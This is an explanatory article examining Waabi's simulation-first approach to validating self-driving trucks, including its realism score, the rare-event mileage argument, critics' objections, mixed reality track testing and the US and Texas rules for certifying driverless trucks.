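# Criticisms of Raquel Urtasun's simulation-first strategy for self-driving trucks, and her replies

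## Urtasun's case for proving trucks safe in simulation

Raquel Urtasun is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and the founder and chief executive of Waabi, a Toronto company that develops self-driving systems for heavy trucks. Under her simulation-first strategy, Waabi does most of its training, testing and safety validation in a simulator and drives on real roads mainly to check the results. Other self-driving companies also use simulators but have relied more on test miles to show that their vehicles are ready. Competitors, journalists and safety specialists have questioned whether Waabi can show this with so few test miles. Nichols reported in *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (2026) that in September 2026 Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, expected deployment across the southern United States by 2027, once the truck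 maker Volvo completes its technical validation.

Urtasun worked on the conventional approach before adopting her simulation-first strategy. She was chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit and left after Uber sold it to Aurora Innovation in 2020, according to the University of Toronto's *In Globe and Mail, Raquel Urtasun discusses 'milestone' in self-driving car development*. She founded Waabi in 2021. Aurora, now a competitor in driverless trucks, was a minor investor in Waabi's first funding round. In FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*, she said that in her years on the conventional approach, testing had kept demanding more staff, money and road miles, and that this plainly would not scale. Axios' *A new way to teach robots to drive* described that approach in 2022. Developers drive cars around to collect sensor data, have people label the trees, curbs and pedestrians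 by hand, train the system on the result and send the cars out again.

### The system and the people in the cab

The Waabi Driver is the software, sensors and onboard computer that drive the truck, and Waabi World is the simulator. Urtasun describes the Driver as an end-to-end system, meaning one that developers train as a whole, from sensor input to driving decision. Older designs chain together modules that engineers tune separately. She also told James (2021), in *Raquel Urtasun explains Waabi’s ‘AI-first’ approach to autonomy*, that engineers can trace why the Driver made a decision, a claim that is important for certification.

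A safety driver sits in the cab, monitors the system and can take over. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023), the company's voluntary safety self-assessment, describes a safety driver working with a "fleet specialist" who watches the system and the surroundings. Unlike a safety driver, an observer in the cab has no driving duties. A driverless truck operates with nobody on board responsible for driving, so it can still carry an observer. Waabi's 2023 wording was stricter and ruled out any human on board "who could control the driving tasks."

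A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company has to show different things for different uses. With a safety driver aboard, Waabi mainly needs to show that the people in the cab can always see what the system is doing and take control. It can't make that argument when the cab is empty, so it bases its driverless case on four claims about the operation itself, one of which is that the company has tested the vehicle thoroughly "in full system simulation and the real world."

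### How Waabi World works

The process begins with a recorded drive. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper Urtasun co-wrote, describes what happens to the recording. Waabi had launched Waabi World the year before, and in *Introducing UniSim, one of the core groundbreaking technologies powering Waabi World* (2023), Urtasun presents UniSim as the technology underneath it.

UniSim takes the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) from a single drive along a road and separates the scene into a static background and moving actors, such as other vehicles. It represents each as a three-dimensional grid of learned features, which a small neural network can turn into shape and appearance at any point. Because the actors are separate from the background, an engineer can delete a car, insert another or send one down a different path. A single drive shows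 only some sides of each vehicle, so the system learns from all the actors what such objects tend to look like and fills in the unseen parts.

UniSim then generates what the truck's sensors would pick up in the edited scene. For the camera, it traces rays from the lens and samples points along each one. It adds up the features at those points, weighting each point by its opacity and by how much light gets past everything in front of it, and a second network turns the sums into an image. It calculates lidar depth in much the same way, as a weighted average of the distances along each laser beam. The viewpoint can move, so the simulated truck can change lanes where the recorded vehicle went straight. Urtasun says Waabi can also reuse recordings from a car for a truck by raising the virtual sensors to the height of the cab.

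Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hard starting point, since recordings are sparse and often come from straight trajectories along the road. Much of their engineering goes into simulating views the original vehicle never had, which are also the views that matter when a truck swerves.

The simulated scene also has to react to the truck. In log replay, the older method, the driving system receives recorded data, which doesn't change even if the system decides to brake. In closed-loop simulation, the scene responds to the system's decisions. Waabi's launch post says its simulator repeats a cycle in which it moves the other road users, generates the sensor data, lets the Waabi Driver decide, moves the truck accordingly, and has the others respond to the truck's new position. *MixSim*, a companion to UniSim, supplies some of this behavior. According to the 2023 self-assessment's summary,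 it infers the route each recorded road user was following, then has that road user follow the route while responding to the truck.

Waabi World also models the truck's momentum, its gear shifts and the tiny delays in its onboard computer, according to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. Urtasun contrasts this completeness with other companies' simulations. She told the University of Toronto that when others in the industry cite millions of simulated miles, they are really testing only motion planning, one component of a large stack. She was describing her rivals, and the description is now old, but the distinction is real. If a simulation gives the planner perfect information about every nearby car, it can't test what happens when the cameras miss one.

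In the fourth step, Waabi uses AI to search for variations of traffic situations that its Driver handles badly and to build scenarios around them, because there are far too many variations to run them all. The Driver then trains on its failures. The simulator returns feedback after each decision, and many copies of the Driver train in parallel while updating one shared model. In Waabi's example of a lane merge, an early version of the Driver collides with the other vehicle, a later version brakes and lets it pass, and the trained version accelerates slightly so that neither has to brake.

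Most of Waabi's later research concerns these last steps. *Simulation*, Waabi's list of its simulation papers, includes work from 2023 on traffic agents that learn in closed loop, on generating safety-critical 3D objects and on how to cover the space of possible tests. *SceneControl* (2024) applies diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to traffic scenes, and a 2026 paper generates traffic scenarios from language. *Flux4D* (2025) returns to reconstruction, this time without supervision. On the whole, the work has moved from copying recorded scenes toward inventing new ones, which is necessary when searching for rare dangers. Invented scenes are also harder to check because there is no recording to compare them with.

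Waabi says its system's skills carry over to roads it has not practiced. Forbes Italia's *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute* (2026) covered a 300-mile test on a route that the company says the truck had not trained on or driven in simulation.

### The rare-event argument

These methods address a statistical problem. In March 2025, Urtasun wrote in *Simulator realism* that human driving leads to roughly one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles and one death per 100 million. Suppose a company wants to show, from road driving alone, that its truck has life-threatening accidents less often than human drivers do. How far must the truck drive, even if it never has one?

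If such accidents occur independently and at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%, which happens when rn is about 3. The required distance is therefore 3 divided by the rate. For one event per 10 million miles it comes to 30 million miles. Urtasun assumes that a truck covers 100,000 miles a year at best, so this means 300 trucks driving for a year without a single such accident. For deaths the figure is 300 million miles, or 3,000 trucks. (Her own example, in which 1,000 trucks need a full year to meet "just one such event," fits the death rate. At one per 10 million miles, that fleet would meet about ten.)

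Thirty million miles is the minimum. One accident, even one caused by pure bad luck, raises the requirement to about 47 million. A truck exactly as safe as the human benchmark has only a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without an accident. A truck twice as safe has a 22% chance, so a company that built one would still usually fail to prove this way that it was safer than a human driver.

Most of the assumptions in the calculation favor road testing. The software must stay the same throughout, but developers constantly retrain learned systems, and strictly speaking, testing starts again from zero with each new version. The test roads, weather and traffic must represent those the truck will work in. If a safety driver is aboard, someone must judge after every takeover whether an accident would have followed.

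The benchmark is less precise than the arithmetic based on it. A month after the March post, Urtasun told Tech Brew that the event occurring every 10 million miles was "bodily injury or a severe accident," which is a broader category than a life-threatening event and so presumably a more frequent one. The mileage required is proportional to the average distance between events, so for an event that happens once per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough.

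A large robotaxi fleet can drive 30 million miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a total more than six times as high, though it is still short of the 300 million needed to assess deaths, and the system changed over those miles. But Waymo drove them after it had taken the human out of the driver's seat, so they could not have been evidence for that decision, which is the one Urtasun is concerned with.

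Urtasun thinks the problem is worse for trucks. Robotaxis often work on busy streets, but many of Waabi's trucks run for hundreds of miles along straight highways, where, she told TTNews, they will not meet enough dangerous situations by chance to test the system fully. The 3-over-r rule is the same on any road, so the difference must lie in what else developers can learn from each mile. City driving is full of cut-ins and jaywalkers, so a developer can learn a lot from near misses long before there is a crash to count, while an empty interstate provides much less of this information. Urtasun also told James that highway driving is easier to solve than city driving. This is consistent with her point about testing, because having fewer hazards makes the task easier but also makes the remaining failures harder to find.

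In *The ultimate driving test for AI*, Urtasun (2025) gives four reasons why staging dangerous scenarios on a closed track is not enough. Each scenario takes as much planning as a movie stunt. Crews cannot repeat it exactly, which makes comparisons between software versions unreliable. A track has only a few vehicles and props, while public roads have millions of different ones. Finally, the most important cases, such as a drunk driver or a pedestrian stepping into traffic, are too dangerous to stage with real people, and dummies are unrealistic.

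Waabi's alternative is to drive a real truck on a track while a version of the simulator alters its camera and lidar readings within milliseconds, so that the truck brakes for a simulated pedestrian. The braking and steering are real, but the test still depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces the pedestrian's appearance and behavior.

The rare-event argument is a strong case against relying on miles alone, but it does not establish that simulation can supply the missing evidence. For that, Urtasun needs a way to estimate real-world risk from simulated failures, and she sketched one to Balakrishnan (2022) in *Raquel Urtasun on the challenge of getting self-driving cars road-ready*. Waabi would run the real and virtual worlds in parallel to see whether the system does the same thing in both. It would then match the simulator's statistics to those of the roads where the trucks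 will operate, and estimate the risk from performance in the simulator. The statistics have to match because Waabi can't calculate an accident rate from a scenario built to make the Driver fail without knowing how often that scenario occurs on the road.

### What she claims, and what the headlines claimed

Urtasun presents simulation as a major part of the safety evidence, but not all of it. She told TTNews that it is "a very important part of the evidence" but "not the only evidence," and added the industry's existing standards and "the traditional Bureau of Motor Vehicles stuff." She told Tech Brew that simulation is "a very big part of the evidence" that the system is safer than a human. Waabi's documents also include physical testing. Its 2023 self-assessment reserves road testing primarily for final validation, and *Redefining safety* gives the order of testing as simulation, closed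 course, low-exposure driving and finally the public road. Urtasun also uses "provably safe" more modestly than the phrase suggests, defining it in *The next frontier* as validation before deployment, with robust scientific evidence forming the safety case.

TTNews went further, with the subheading "Simulations Can Prove the Real Trucks Are Safe, Startup Says" and an opening sentence that described Waabi as proving trucks safe "without having to run them for miles on real roads." Urtasun has at times invited this reading. In EPFL's *Self-driving technology needs AI as its focal point*, she said Waabi's simulator "eliminates the need for millions of miles of road testing," which still allows for some road testing. At a trade summit, she said that with a good enough virtual world, a company can develop, test and validate "all in simulation" (quoted in Maiden's *Upgraded testing may be key to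 advancing self-driving evolution*). That remark is harder to reconcile with the careful version of her claim.

Urtasun stated her case most exactly in the March 2025 post, where she wrote that simulation can "dramatically reduce" the road driving a developer needs if the developer can prove the simulator realistic "across a comprehensive range of situations." Waabi cites a realism score of 99.7% as evidence that it has met this condition.

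## Whether simulation can stand in for road miles

Waabi obtains its realism score by having the same software drive the same stretch of highway in a real truck and in Waabi World. According to a March 2025 TTNews article, Waabi records the real truck's sensor data and the state of the driving software during the drive. Engineers then copy a chosen moment from the recording into the simulator and run the simulation from there in closed loop. Waabi measures how far the virtual truck's path strayed from the real one's.

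Each run lasts only about 20 seconds because small differences compound. If the virtual truck brakes a moment late, the car behind it reacts differently, and the simulated scene soon has little in common with the real one. Waabi runs many thousands of these short simulations.

Comparing paths has the advantage of testing the whole simulator at once. Urtasun lists faults that can make the two paths diverge, including wrong behavior by other drivers, inaccurate sensor data, computing delays and poorly modeled gear shifts. A simulator with realistic images could still do badly on this test because its virtual truck changes gear too smoothly.

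### What 99.7% measures

The formula in Urtasun's March 2025 post is short:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun explained the result to TTNews using the example of a truck traveling at 30 meters per second. She said that after the truck has advanced 30 meters, Waabi can predict "where everything will be within 10 centimeters." Ten centimeters is 0.33% of 30 meters, and subtracting that from 100% gives about 99.7%.

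Her example doesn't quite fit the formula. "Within 10 centimeters" sounds like a limit, but the formula uses an average. "Everything" would include the other vehicles, but the formula compares only the truck's own two paths. The post doesn't define "relative" either. The example suggests that Waabi divides the gap between the paths by the distance driven, in which case the same score allows a larger gap the farther the truck goes. A 20-second snippet at 30 meters per second covers 600 meters, and 0.33% of that is 2 meters. A virtual truck 2 meters too far forward is less than a tenth of a second early, which hardly matters, but one 2 meters too far to the left is partly in the next lane. Waabi may well avoid this problem, for instance by scoring sideways errors separately, but it hasn't said so.

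Dividing by distance would also produce higher scores at highway speeds. Over one second, an error of 10 centimeters gives 99.7% at 30 meters per second but 99.0% at 10 meters per second, a normal city speed. This matters because people have begun to apply the 99.7% figure beyond trucks. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) presented it as a measure of how closely a robotaxi's real driving matches its simulated driving, but the five examples in Urtasun's post are all lane changes and merges of the kind a truck makes on a highway.

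Those five examples score 99.8, 99.7, 99.3, 99.3 and 99.0, an average of 99.4. Three are below the headline 99.7%, presumably because Waabi chose lively scenes for its videos and the full set includes quieter ones. A truck holding its lane on an empty interstate will follow nearly the same path in even a crude simulator, so quiet snippets raise the average without testing the simulator much. To interpret the 99.7%, a reader would need to know how many snippets went into it, how Waabi chose them and how widely the results varied, but Urtasun's post doesn't include this information.

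The spread of errors matters because an average can hide a few large ones. Suppose the virtual truck is off by 0.2% of the distance driven in 990 snippets out of 1,000, and by 10% in the other ten. The average error is 0.298%, so the score is still 99.7%. Yet in each of those ten snippets, the virtual truck could be 60 meters from where the real one was, perhaps because the real truck braked hard and the virtual one did not. Those would be the snippets worth studying for a safety argument. Nothing suggests that Waabi's results look like this, but the published figure can't rule it out.

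In the post, Urtasun nevertheless called the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving.

### Shotton's criticism and the call for disclosure

Jamie Shotton is chief scientist of Wayve, a driverless-car company that competes with Waabi. When the score came out, he told TTNews that a 99.7% match was "a strong result," but that Waabi had shared nothing beyond the blog post. "Without technical details, its significance is unclear," he said. Shotton has a commercial interest, but his complaint is correct, as anyone can check by reading the post.

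He also defended road testing, which he said exposes a vehicle to "spontaneous and complex interactions that simulation alone may not fully replicate." Wayve and Waabi both favor a mix of real and virtual testing, and they disagree mainly about how much of each to use.

Waabi does not appear to have supplied the missing details since. In its 2023 self-assessment, it promised to publish details of its key methods, including the performance of its simulation tools, as it approached its first driverless sign-off. It has continued to publish research on building simulators, such as a 2026 conference paper on reconstructing urban scenes by Urtasun, Jingkang Wang (a co-author of UniSim) and others. Such papers let other researchers examine the techniques, but not the data behind the score. The recent posts listed on Waabi's website, which run to the start of customer operations in Texas, include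 no technical report on the score. Urtasun was still citing 99.7% to Axios in February 2026, eleven months after she announced it, although the driving software and the simulator had presumably both changed by then.

There is no sign that anyone outside Waabi has checked its realism score either. The University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators* reports the score as Waabi's "by its own metric." Waymo, the robotaxi company, announced in November 2025 that the testing and certification firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case program against industry standards, but that audit did not measure how realistic Waymo's simulator is. Waabi has published a formula and a number for realism, while Waymo told Axios only that internal benchmarks put its simulator at "the highest level of realism to date."

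Urtasun bases her challenge to rivals on this. "Show me your number," she told them through TTNews. A few weeks later she told FreightWaves that self-driving companies "are not open at all about their safety" and that their safety cases are "very boilerplate." She said that safety shouldn't be proprietary and that, as a scientist, she wanted to see the proof. She also offered regulators access to Waabi's simulator.

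Her complaint about the industry is fair, since Axios found almost a year later that other companies still did not share similar measurements. But Shotton had asked for the details behind Waabi's number, and his request is still valid whether or not Wayve publishes its own. Waabi has not yet proved its number by the standard Urtasun set in the FreightWaves interview.

Even if every company published a number, the numbers would be hard to compare because each company would choose its own roads and scenarios. The score also depends on the driving software, because software that responds the same way to slightly different images will follow the same path even when the simulator's images are mediocre. A useful comparison would need a common set of scenarios, preferably chosen by someone other than the companies. Giving regulators access to the simulator could help more than ranking the companies,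 provided the regulators could also choose the real drives to compare it with.

### Agreement in ordinary driving and in rare crashes

Full disclosure would not solve a harder problem. Urtasun argues that severe accidents are too rare for road driving to show how a truck handles them. By the same reasoning, they are too rare for recorded drives to show how well a simulator reproduces them.

At highway speed, 10,000 snippets of 20 seconds cover about 3,700 miles. If a severe accident happens once every 10 million miles, the chance that those snippets include one is about 1 in 2,700. With 100,000 snippets, it is about 1 in 270. To collect enough real accidents for a paired comparison, Waabi would have to drive the distances that Urtasun says are impractical.

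Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that a company that shows a match across enough situations has "basically" proven "there's no difference between the real world and simulation." That conclusion holds for situations like those in the sample. Extending it to crashes requires an inference, and the dispute is largely about how good that inference is.

The argument for simulation has some merit, because a dangerous situation consists mostly of things that also happen in safe driving, such as cars cutting in, traffic stopping abruptly, and rain blurring the cameras. According to TTNews, Waabi's snippets include hard braking and oncoming traffic. A simulator that reproduces each of these well is unlikely to fail completely when two of them coincide.

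But the paired test also evaluates the simulator in the conditions that are easiest to simulate. A high score means that the virtual truck stayed close to the recorded path, so the simulator seldom had to generate the unrecorded views that a swerve would require. Other drivers are easier to simulate in ordinary traffic, where a model that predicts they will keep their lane and speed will usually be right. Far less data exists on what people do in the second before a collision. A heavy truck's tires and trailer also behave differently at the limit of their grip than in a gentle lane change.

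A safety case depends more on whether a simulator reproduces failures than on whether it reproduces ordinary paths. The virtual truck should fail in the same situations as the real one, and only in those. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compares a physical self-driving car with its digital twin, describes an earlier digital twin of an autonomous truck at a distribution center, whose developers had not tested whether it reproduced real-world failures. It also cites a study in which two simulators agreed poorly on test results, and when simulators disagree about whether a car fails, at least one of them is wrong about what would happen on the road.

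That evidence predates neural simulators like Waabi World, and the technology has improved a lot since. But according to the survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it remains a goal to make simulated driving so realistic that software developed there needs minimal adjustment on a real vehicle.

Waabi has some evidence that it has come close. Urtasun told FreightWaves that the Waabi Driver handled rain flawlessly the first time it drove in rain on the road, without any training in wet conditions. Nobody had to intervene on the 300-mile test over an unfamiliar route, according to MATR's *This Canadian Robotrucker Says Its AI Now Drives Highways Without Advance Training* (2026). These are good signs for the Driver, but they reveal less about the simulator, since a drive without failures can't show whether Waabi World predicts failures correctly. The test was also short, so it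 rules out only intervention rates higher than one per 100 miles, with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that gives 30 million miles for severe accidents.

### Hazards nobody thought to simulate

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of self-driving systems, told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Supporters of simulation sometimes reply by pointing to the number of scenarios it can generate. FreightWaves' *Who is teaching autonomous trucks how to drive?*, for example, credited Waabi World at its 2022 launch with generating "an infinite number of possibilities." But an infinite set of scenarios can still omit some hazards, just as the infinite set of even numbers omits every odd number.

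Koopman also objected to relying on synthetic data to design systems such as robotaxis. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asked. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to the US highway safety regulator, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate a simulated world, and predicted that it would lead to deaths. She argued that only testing can show that these simulators are good enough, and that companies are not doing enough of it.

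Both were talking about AI-generated worlds in general, in an article that dealt with Waymo as much as with Waabi. Their criticism is partly right about Waabi. The recorded drives provide a ground truth for the paired tests, but the scenarios that Waabi invents to find its Driver's weaknesses have none, and the case for needing fewer road miles depends heavily on those scenarios.

Jesse Levinson, co-founder and chief technology officer of Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, a competitor, was an earlier skeptic. "No one has yet built the Matrix for self-driving cars," he said in coverage of the 2022 launch, which the 311 Institute's *This super realistic virtual world is a training school for self-driving cars* reproduces. Waabi had no vehicles at the time, so it had nothing to compare its simulator with. The realism score addresses Levinson's doubt only for ordinary highway driving.

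Urtasun responded to the problem of missing hazards in Trucknews' *Waabi applying AI and simulations to advance autonomous trucks*, saying that "everything that you see in the world can directly be translated into the simulator." This helps a company prepare for hazards it has already encountered, but it can simulate a new one only if someone has seen or imagined it. In the same interview, she said that the better a driving system gets, the more a company has to drive to find its remaining problems. A simulator's remaining problems also take more driving to find as it improves.

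In its 2023 safety self-assessment, Waabi limits its safety case to critical, likely and "reasonably expectable" events, and says that unknown hazards and extremely unlikely events are not reasonably expectable. The safety case, as the company described it then, therefore doesn't claim to cover what Koopman is worried about. Every developer has to draw some such line, though, because nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of.

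The document also contains a more practical safeguard, a cap on the number of miles in a given deployment. If an unforeseen hazard comes up once every 10 million miles, the chance of meeting it in the first 100,000 is about 1%. A cap works regardless of how realistic the simulator is, but only while the operation stays small.

### Paired tests and overall statistics

Urtasun argues that Waabi's method is stricter than the usual practice of comparing overall statistics, such as how often a vehicle brakes hard in simulation and on the road. In her example, a system brakes hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and on the road because it falsely detects shreds of tire. She is right that this is a weakness of the usual practice, since the totals could match even if the simulator got every individual case wrong, an error that a paired test would reveal.

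Estimating risk still requires overall statistics, and the plan Urtasun described to Balakrishnan in 2022 relied on them. Paired tests can help show how likely the truck is to crash in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. A simulator might perfectly predict what the truck does when a car comes toward it on the wrong side of the highway, but still give a badly wrong accident rate because it makes such drivers appear only a tenth as often as they do on real roads. The frequency of rare events is also hard to measure.

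The paired method tests realism better than the one it replaces, and it addresses the objection that Waabi's simulator might be right on average for the wrong reasons. But it doesn't address the objection about rare crashes, because a simulated crash can only be paired with a recording of a real one.

### Mixed reality testing

Mixed reality testing, Waabi's name for its track tests with simulated hazards, comes closer. Urtasun compared it to "putting goggles on a self-driving vehicle" in FreightWaves' *Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety*. By July 2025 Waabi had used the method for about two years and could run thousands of track tests a day, according to Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (2025). The tests can include collisions that no driver could avoid. In one of Urtasun's examples, a virtual drunk driver heads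 straight for the truck to test how well the Waabi Driver limits the damage. Waabi can grade each test automatically because the computer has the exact position of every virtual object.

Urtasun calls the result "first-of-its-kind," but the general idea, known as vehicle-in-the-loop testing, is older. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as widely used, though expensive with full-size vehicles. The paper also notes that digital twins based on physical models have a "reality gap" because the models are imprecise. Waabi's contribution seems to be a neural simulator fast enough to alter camera and lidar data on the truck's own computer.

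Because the method uses a real truck, Waabi doesn't have to trust a model of how 80,000 pounds behave in an emergency stop, which removes one large source of doubt. The hazard is still virtual, however. If Waabi World makes pedestrians slightly too easy to see at dusk, the truck will stop for them both in pure simulation and on the track, and the results will agree because both tests contain the same error. Someone at Waabi also still has to think of the hazard or write software to generate it.

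Waabi now also says that mixed reality testing lets it put rare and dangerous situations "into live operations" without risk to people or cargo. It doesn't explain how that works in traffic, where a truck that brakes hard for a simulated pedestrian endangers the car behind it.

Track tests could do more for the simulator's credibility than Urtasun suggests. Waabi could push a foam car into the path of a real truck, recreate the same foam car in Waabi World, and compare the two emergency stops. Urtasun dismisses crash dummies and other props as fundamentally unrealistic. That is a good reason not to rely on them when testing the Driver, but it matters much less when testing the simulator, which would only have to reproduce the prop. These comparisons would extend the paired test to violent braking and swerving, where recorded highway driving offers the least evidence.

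## Whether a learned driving system can be certified

However realistic Waabi World is, someone has to decide whether its results justify sending out a truck with no one in the cab, and in the United States that is mostly up to the company. A truck can meet every legal requirement without anyone outside the company examining how well it drives.

### What the law requires

Under self-certification, American vehicle makers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2020). These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors. The agency can test for compliance, but makers don't need its approval first.

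None of the standards sets a level of performance for automated driving. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a voluntary oversight program, confirms that a company can generally add a driving system to a compliant vehicle without the agency's permission. A truck with good brakes and lamps therefore stays compliant even if its software drives badly. The agency can still investigate defects, demand crash reports and use its recall powers, but it mostly does so once a vehicle is on the road.

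Work on a federal driving standard is at an early stage. According to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, there is "no uniform approach" to assessing automated driving. The agenda lists October 2026 as the date for a first notice, in which NHTSA would only ask for comments. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, considers this a possible step toward formal certification.

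Trucks are also regulated by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), whose operating rules assume a human driver. In *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), FMCSA asked the public how to adapt them. It was still developing its proposal in September 2026, according to *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). The next month it gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption from the rule that a driver must place warning triangles on the road when a truck breaks down. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the trucks may use flashing beacons instead, though a drivers' association questioned whether the beacons are safe. Federal regulators have not yet decided how well a driverless truck must drive.

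Since May 28, 2026, Texas, where Waabi carries freight for customers, has required companies to have a state authorization to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines a human driver as someone in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. A safety driver seems to meet that definition, but a truck carrying only an observer with no driving duties would need the authorization.

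To get an authorization, a company must state in writing that each vehicle can obey traffic law, has a recording device, complies with federal law, can bring itself to a stable stop if the driving system fails, and is registered and insured. It must also give the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. If the application is complete, the Department of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" it. The authorization is free and doesn't expire. The law doesn't require test results, mileage or a safety case, and the statement about federal law is little evidence of how well the vehicle drives, because federal law has no standard for that.

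The department can suspend an authorization immediately if the company fails to keep its documents current. If a truck drives dangerously, however, the department must first determine that the truck is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem, and it acts against the authorization only if the company fails to certify that it has done so and explain how. Police can enforce traffic law in the meantime, and Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced an online form for public complaints.

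In March 2025, TTNews wrote that Waabi had to demonstrate its system's safety to regulators before it could take the human out of the truck. Neither the federal rules nor the Texas law requires such a demonstration. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would come closer. It would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Brooks (2026), who directs the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, testified that the draft would still allow deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities." He also objected at the hearing that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported.

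### What a safety case adds

The Texas form contains only conclusions. In a safety case, a company also has to give its reasons, so a critic can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them.

Waabi's 2023 self-assessment takes its approach to safety claims from UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. Besides the claim about thorough testing, Waabi intends to show that its service improves traffic safety as it grows, that it is at least as reliable as a human-driven fleet in all safety-relevant respects, and that experts run it under established procedures.

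Waabi also draws on two standards for finding hazards. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a steering motor that fails. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as software misreading a clear camera image. These hazards are the main worry with a learned system, yet Waabi says only that it will "consider" ISO 21448. It commits more firmly to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures to control a system and so can also find hazards that involve no broken part. For road tests with a safety driver, it follows SAE J3018.

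Waabi describes this as borrowing "suitable elements" from the standards. That is a reasonable way to design a new product, but it is not the same as having an outside assessor confirm that the product meets them.

Even full conformance to the published standards would not settle whether a system is safe. In its 2025 proposal, NHTSA noted that the standards don't define specific ways to measure performance or set acceptable values. It also wrote that current methods "cannot conclusively determine" whether an automated driving system is safe. The agency wanted independent specialists to assess each applicant's safety case, but said that participation in the program would not assure safety. These reservations apply to every developer, including those that use more hand-written code than Waabi.

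### The objection to learned driving

A safety case is harder to write for a learned system. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the code that makes a truck stop at a red light, and a reviewer can read it. In a neural network, that behavior depends on a huge number of numerical weights, and no single weight represents "red light." If the truck runs the light, nobody can find a faulty line of code. The usual remedy is more training, but this changes weights that the network also uses for merging and braking, so fixing one failure can cause another.

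Chris Urmson, chief executive of Aurora, Waabi's competitor in driverless trucks, makes a version of this argument in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024). He predicted that developers of a "pure end-to-end system" would get "bogged down in a game of whack-a-mole." In one of his examples, a network that imitates people will roll through stop signs because people often do, and its developers will have to add code to make it stop. He thinks such patches will turn the system into an "unmaintainable quagmire." He therefore expects that any system sold as end-to-end won't be end-to-end in practice.

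Aurora instead writes the firm rules of the road into its system as invariants, conditions the software must always satisfy, and has the system learn the rest from expert drivers. Invariants have the advantage that a reviewer can read them. But a rule about red lights works only if the truck detects the light, and Aurora uses learned models too. Urmson also concedes that the traffic code can't specify how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in. Severe accidents often depend on such judgments, so Aurora also relies on the learned part of its system for much of the hardest driving.

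Urmson criticizes pure end-to-end systems in general and doesn't name Waabi. Whether his criticism applies to the Waabi Driver depends on how the Driver works.

### Waabi's "interpretable and verifiable" system

Waabi denies that its Driver is a black box. It says the software is modular and produces "intermediate interpretable representations" that let it trace and validate every decision. On its current safety page, Waabi calls the system "fully interpretable," and in its announcement with Volvo it calls the Driver "the only interpretable and verifiable end-to-end AI model" capable of true generalization.

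A system can be both modular and end-to-end. It can have separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path, each with an output that an engineer can read. It is still end-to-end if training uses errors in the final driving decision to correct all the parts, so that the detector learns to pick out what matters for planning.

Urtasun worked on such designs before she founded Waabi. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, a 2019 paper she co-wrote at Uber, describes a network that takes lidar data and a map and produces detected objects, their predicted paths, and a penalty for each position the car could occupy over the next few seconds. The system then generates many physically possible paths, adds up the penalties along each, and picks the path with the lowest total. An engineer can see which objects the network detected, whether the chosen path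 crosses any of their predicted paths, and how much higher the rejected paths' totals were. Waabi's current planner may differ, but the company's description of its Driver fits this pattern.

Waabi also checks the Driver's commands before the truck carries them out. Waabi says in its self-assessment that the software tests steering, braking and acceleration commands in several steps to make sure they are within approved limits. These tests would stop a violent jerk of the wheel at highway speed, but a smooth lane change into an occupied lane could still pass because each command would be within the limits. To catch that error, the software would have to compare the planned path with the surrounding traffic, and the comparison would fail if the Driver had not detected the other vehicle.

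If Waabi's description is accurate, its Driver is not the pure end-to-end system that Urmson criticized. Readable outputs also help engineers trace failures. If a truck brakes hard on an empty road and the log contains a pedestrian where there was only a shred of tire, the engineers know that the detector was at fault and can look for similar cases.

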